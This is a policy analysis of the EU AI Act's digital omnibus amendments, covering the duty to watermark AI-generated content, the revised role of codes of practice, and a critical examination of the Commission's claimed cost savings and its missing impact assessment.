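Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. A marked deepfake can still be illegal. Marking is meant for the much larger amount of AI-made content that is lawful but could mislead people about its origin.

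A provider can, for example, add a label to a file's metadata or hide a pattern in the pixels of an image. Metadata are easy to read but can disappear when someone takes a screenshot. A hidden pattern is harder to remove, but only software designed to detect it can find it. Text is harder to mark because a short message has little room for a pattern, and rewriting the message can destroy the mark.

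The Act allows for these differences by requiring marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The duty does not apply if the AI only assists with standard editing, does not substantially alter what the user put in, or is legally authorised for use against crime. A tool that corrects spelling should therefore be exempt, while one that writes a whole article from a short instruction is not.

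The omnibus did not change the duty itself, only its start date for older systems.

| System | 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| On the market from 2 August 2026 | From the start | From the start | From the start |

Article 111(4) gave an image generator that went on sale in 2025 four extra months to start marking its output, while one launched in September 2026 had to do so from the first day. According to recital 38, providers of existing systems needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. That is a fair reason for some delay, since adding a watermark to a finished product can mean changing how it generates content, but it is less clear why the delay was four months rather than six.

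The extra time did not cover the other transparency duties. For instance, deployers have had to disclose deepfakes to the public since 2 August 2026, even if their tool did not yet add a machine-readable mark. Providers that fail to mark their output now risk the fines for ordinary breaches.

### What the codes of practice are now worth

Companies can look to a voluntary code of practice for the technical detail that Article 50 leaves out. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The omnibus removed that option for codes on marking (Article 50(7)) and on general-purpose models (Article 56(6)).

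The Commission must now assess whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result. According to Recital 41, formal approval was unnecessary because these codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Following an adequate code on marking therefore gives a company good evidence that it complies, but an authority can still find that its marks do not work. Companies can also comply without following the code, though they will have to explain more about how they do so.

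Providers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties by relying on a code of practice that the Commission has found adequate. Recital 41 cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) for this. The second reference seems to be a mistake for Article 55(2), because Article 54(2) is about the representatives of companies outside the EU.

If the Commission finds the voluntary code on marking AI-made content inadequate, it can still adopt an implementing act with binding common rules. This gives companies a reason to take the code seriously, since the binding rules could be stricter.

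Jarovsky lists the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content among the official resources for complying with Article 50, along with Commission guidelines, a set of questions and answers, and three studies of marking and detection techniques. It is unclear whether the Commission had assessed the code as adequate by early December 2026. The duty to mark content now applies to every system covered by that duty, but without that assessment, a provider that follows the code cannot be sure how much weight an authority will give it.

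## How large are the promised savings, and how good is the evidence for them?

The Commission estimated that its AI proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year, almost all of it from postponing the high-risk rules and removing the duty on companies to ensure AI literacy. Parliament and the Council kept a literacy duty, so the adopted text should save less, but nobody seems to have published a new estimate. The evidence for the original figure is thin, consisting mainly of a survey with 44 replies, a 2021 impact assessment and several assumptions.

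### The €5 billion figure covers much more than AI

According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the digital measures could save businesses "up to" €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to the rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The Commission's staff working document, published the same day, gave the figure as "at least" €5 billion. The Commission expected yearly savings of €1.34 billion and one-off savings of €1.04 billion, which come to about €5 billion over three years. The AI proposal accounts for between 22% and 32% of the yearly savings.

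*The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since said the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were cutting administrative costs by around €17 billion a year. The AI proposal would account for about 2% of that. The Commission's target for the end of its term in 2029 is €37.5 billion. *Omnibus to Nowhere* (Vauchez, 2026) objects that the Commission has not shown how savings of this kind would lead to growth.

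### How the Commission reached its estimate

The Commission put a value on only five measures.

| Measure in the proposal | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million in costs | €68–204 million |
| No literacy duty on companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
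| Simplified documentation for SMCs | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |

Excluding the delay to the high-risk rules, the promised savings total about €229 million, and the literacy duty accounts for 97% of that. The other three measures together would save about €6 million a year across the EU.

The real savings could also be higher than the estimate. The Commission said it had no reliable evidence to put a value on the remaining measures, such as more flexible monitoring after sale or wider real-world testing.

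### What drives the literacy figure

The number of companies, 222,750, has a statistical basis because it is 13.5% of the EU's companies with at least ten staff. There is no statistical basis for the estimated cost per company of up to €1,000 a year on top of what it would have spent on training anyway.

The €1,000 average is essentially a guess. The Commission reasoned that the average must be much lower than the AI Pact survey suggested, partly because many companies train their staff without being told to. This reasoning is sensible, but it would justify €300 or €2,000 just as well. At the €40 an hour that the Commission used for registration, €1,000 pays for 25 hours of work.

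The total is proportional to this assumption. It also depends on how many companies use AI, so the table includes the newer figure of 20%.

| Average extra cost per company | 13.5% of companies use AI | 20% of companies use AI |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | €22 million | €33 million |
| €500 | €111 million | €165 million |
| €1,000 | €223 million | €330 million |
| €2,000 | €446 million | €660 million |

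All these figures leave out companies with fewer than ten staff, although the duty applies to them too.

The Commission also calculated that the saving could reach €1.24 billion by 2030 if 75% of companies used AI by then, the EU's target. The saving per company would stay the same, and the total would grow only because more companies would otherwise have been subject to the duty.

### What drives the delay figure

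The delay accounts for between 23% and 47% of the total estimated savings. The Commission started with its 2021 cost estimates for the high-risk rules, which were at most €100–500 million a year for compliance and €100 million a year for verification. It then asked how much more companies would pay if the rules started before the standards were ready.

In the AI Pact survey, 20% of those who answered the question about costs expected their costs to rise by at least 80%. Another 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. These percentages are consistent with 15 respondents, or possibly 30.

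The Commission did not show how it got from these answers to an average of 34%, but the following calculation gives exactly that number:

- 20% of respondents × 80% = 16%
- 13.33% of respondents × 65% (the midpoint) = 8.7%
- 26.67% of respondents × 35% (the midpoint) = 9.3%.

If the Commission did this, it treated everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those respondents out raises the average to about 57% and the saving to €113–340 million. The Commission may have underestimated this part, although 15 answers are a poor basis for either number.

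The Commission also listed the saving as recurring, even though companies avoid the extra cost only while the standards are missing. The saving should end once the standards are available.

The savings also depend on the standards arriving in time. The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the standards for hiring tools are still missing in December 2027, providers of those tools will face the extra cost then.

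### How much survives in the adopted text?

For most of the measures, the available figures allow only a rough answer.

| Measure | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | Similar during the delay, if the standards arrive in time |
| Literacy duty | €222.75 million | Unknown, but probably much less |
| Supervision by the AI Office | €3.7 million | Probably somewhat less |
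| Simplified documentation for SMCs | €2.5 million | €1–2.5 million |
| Registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | Perhaps €30,000 |

The literacy duty matters most and is the hardest to recalculate. For example, the 40-person company with the hiring tool still has to train seven people. A three-hour session would take 21 hours of staff time, or €840 at €40 an hour, which is most of the €1,000 the Commission expected such a company to save.

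The company can still save what it would have spent working out what "sufficient" meant and checking that everyone had reached that level. If that were a quarter of the cost, the saving across the EU would be about €56 million a year. The quarter is only an illustration, because the Commission never separated the cost of training from the cost of uncertainty.

If leaving out the summary and the list of countries saves each company half an hour on registration, 1,485 companies would save a total of €29,700 at €40 an hour. The lower figure for SMC documentation corrects the apparent mistake, described earlier, in the number of companies.

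The Commission calculated the supervision saving by comparing 117 national posts with 55 at the AI Office. It assumed that ten countries would each need ten people and the other 17 would need one each. Elsewhere in the same document, it said the AI Office would need 53 posts, which would raise the saving slightly. It also assumed that an AI Office employee costs the same €30 an hour as a national one. The exceptions that Parliament and the Council added will leave more work with national authorities, but the Commission's figures do not show how many posts that work requires.

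The measures other than the delay would save roughly €60 million a year if a quarter of the literacy saving remains, and about €5–6 million if none of it does, compared with €229 million in the proposal.

These totals leave out everything that Parliament and the Council added. Removing duplicate duties for medical devices and other products could save manufacturers more than all the simplified forms, but nobody can estimate the effect until the Commission has decided which duties to limit. The new supplier duties and the bans on sexual deepfakes will cost some companies money.

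### What is known about actual costs

In November 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that there were no reliable calculations of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of it did not apply yet. The 2021 impact assessment of the draft law had forecast a maximum cost of about €10,000 for a company that provides high-risk systems, not counting verification.

The AI Pact survey of September 2025 is the best evidence of actual spending, but only its answers on AI literacy concern a duty that already applied. No comparable survey from 2026 seems to have been published. Researchers won't be able to measure the full cost of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029.

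The consultations give some idea of where the burden comes from. In the panel of SMEs, 30% named uncertainty about the law's scope and the applicable rules as a difficulty, and 18% named access to standards, guidance and similar tools. Only 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplication. Among the AI Pact companies, 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 72% said a central platform for guidance would be the most helpful measure.

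This suggests that many companies have more trouble finding out what the Act requires than complying with it. Good guidance might therefore save them more than shorter forms would. The Commission partly agreed, writing that legislative amendments could not solve many of the problems. Amending the law can also add to the uncertainty for a while, because companies that learned the 2024 text now have to learn a new one.

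### Why was there no impact assessment?

Before proposing a significant law, the Commission normally compares several options and estimates their economic and social effects, but it did not do so for the Omnibus. In its proposal, it argued that the amendments were technical and would help to implement rules that politicians had already agreed, and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

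This describes some changes reasonably well, such as the codes for notified bodies. It does not fit the literacy duty, for which there were at least four options: keep it, soften it, hand it to governments or delete it. Parliament and the Council also found alternatives to the Commission's ideas on registration, sensitive data and fines, so there were options to compare on those as well.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for counting savings without counting costs. Under the Commission's own guidance, officials should also consider indirect costs and make sure that savings do not reduce a law's benefits. Dropping registration, for instance, could have made enforcement more expensive for authorities, perhaps by more than the €148,500 that companies would have saved. Governments would also have had to pay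 for the training and information meant to replace the literacy duty.

*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study published in February for Parliament's internal market committee, also found the evidence weak. It recommended that the Commission justify each major amendment separately, including who would gain or lose from it. The study relied on interviews and early reactions, so it does not provide the missing figures either. It did find broad support for several parts of the AI proposal, including relief for SMCs, simpler certification and central supervision of some complex systems. The lack of an assessment matters less for those parts than for the ones that weaken a safeguard.

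The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, also gave an opinion in March. In its reply, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission welcomed the Committee's support for the relief for smaller companies, the AI Office's sandbox and the later deadlines. It resisted a simpler approach for AI that companies use internally, because the Act leaves most such uses unregulated and a recruitment tool can affect people's opportunities wherever it is used. The reply does not discuss the savings or the missing impact assessment.

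The Commission's best defence for not doing a full assessment is that it had little time, but this explains only the rush to postpone the high-risk rules. Those rules were due to start less than nine months after the proposal, and a full assessment could have taken much of that period. The Commission could have proposed the delay separately and assessed the other changes properly afterwards.

The Jacques Delors Centre also warned that the omnibus could be open to legal challenge. The Court of Justice does not always require an impact assessment, but legislators must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The risk now seems fairly low for the AI amendments, because Parliament and the Council restored several safeguards the Commission wanted to remove. The normal deadline for asking the EU courts to annul the regulation has also passed, though a national court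 could still refer a question about its validity to the Court of Justice.

### Too timid or too drastic?

Stan (2026) writes in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considered the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who believes that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, wanted the changes to go further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Business groups had been more welcoming when the Commission published its digital package in November 2025. BusinessEurope, which represents national employers' federations, called the package an important milestone, but the technology association CCIA Europe asked for bolder action, as Skiotytė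 and Sadauskaitė note.

Raposo is right that providers of most high-risk systems will still face the same basic requirements when the delay ends. The omnibus also left the threshold for models with systemic risk unchanged, although some large companies had asked for a new one. But the Commission's consultation gave it little reason to make bigger changes. In the call for evidence, the Commission found that all groups of respondents wanted targeted changes rather than a major overhaul, because they valued legal certainty.

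The digital rights network EDRi called the package a major rollback of digital protections. It was judging the whole package, including proposed changes to the GDPR that are not part of the AI regulation, and it did so before Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty and the strict test for sensitive data. Its criticism therefore applies much better to the Commission's plans than to the AI Act as it now stands, though the Act does offer less protection than the 2024 text in a few places, such as AI literacy.

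The Jacques Delors Centre doubts that looser rules will mainly help European companies, because large foreign technology companies have the lawyers and money to take advantage of any ambiguity. The changes to the text only partly address this concern. The relief for SMEs and SMCs helps offset that advantage, but the softer literacy duty benefits companies of every size. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė add that regulatory relief alone is unlikely to change Europe's position in the AI industry. The experts and commentators they cite point to larger obstacles, including fragmented markets, underdeveloped capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws.
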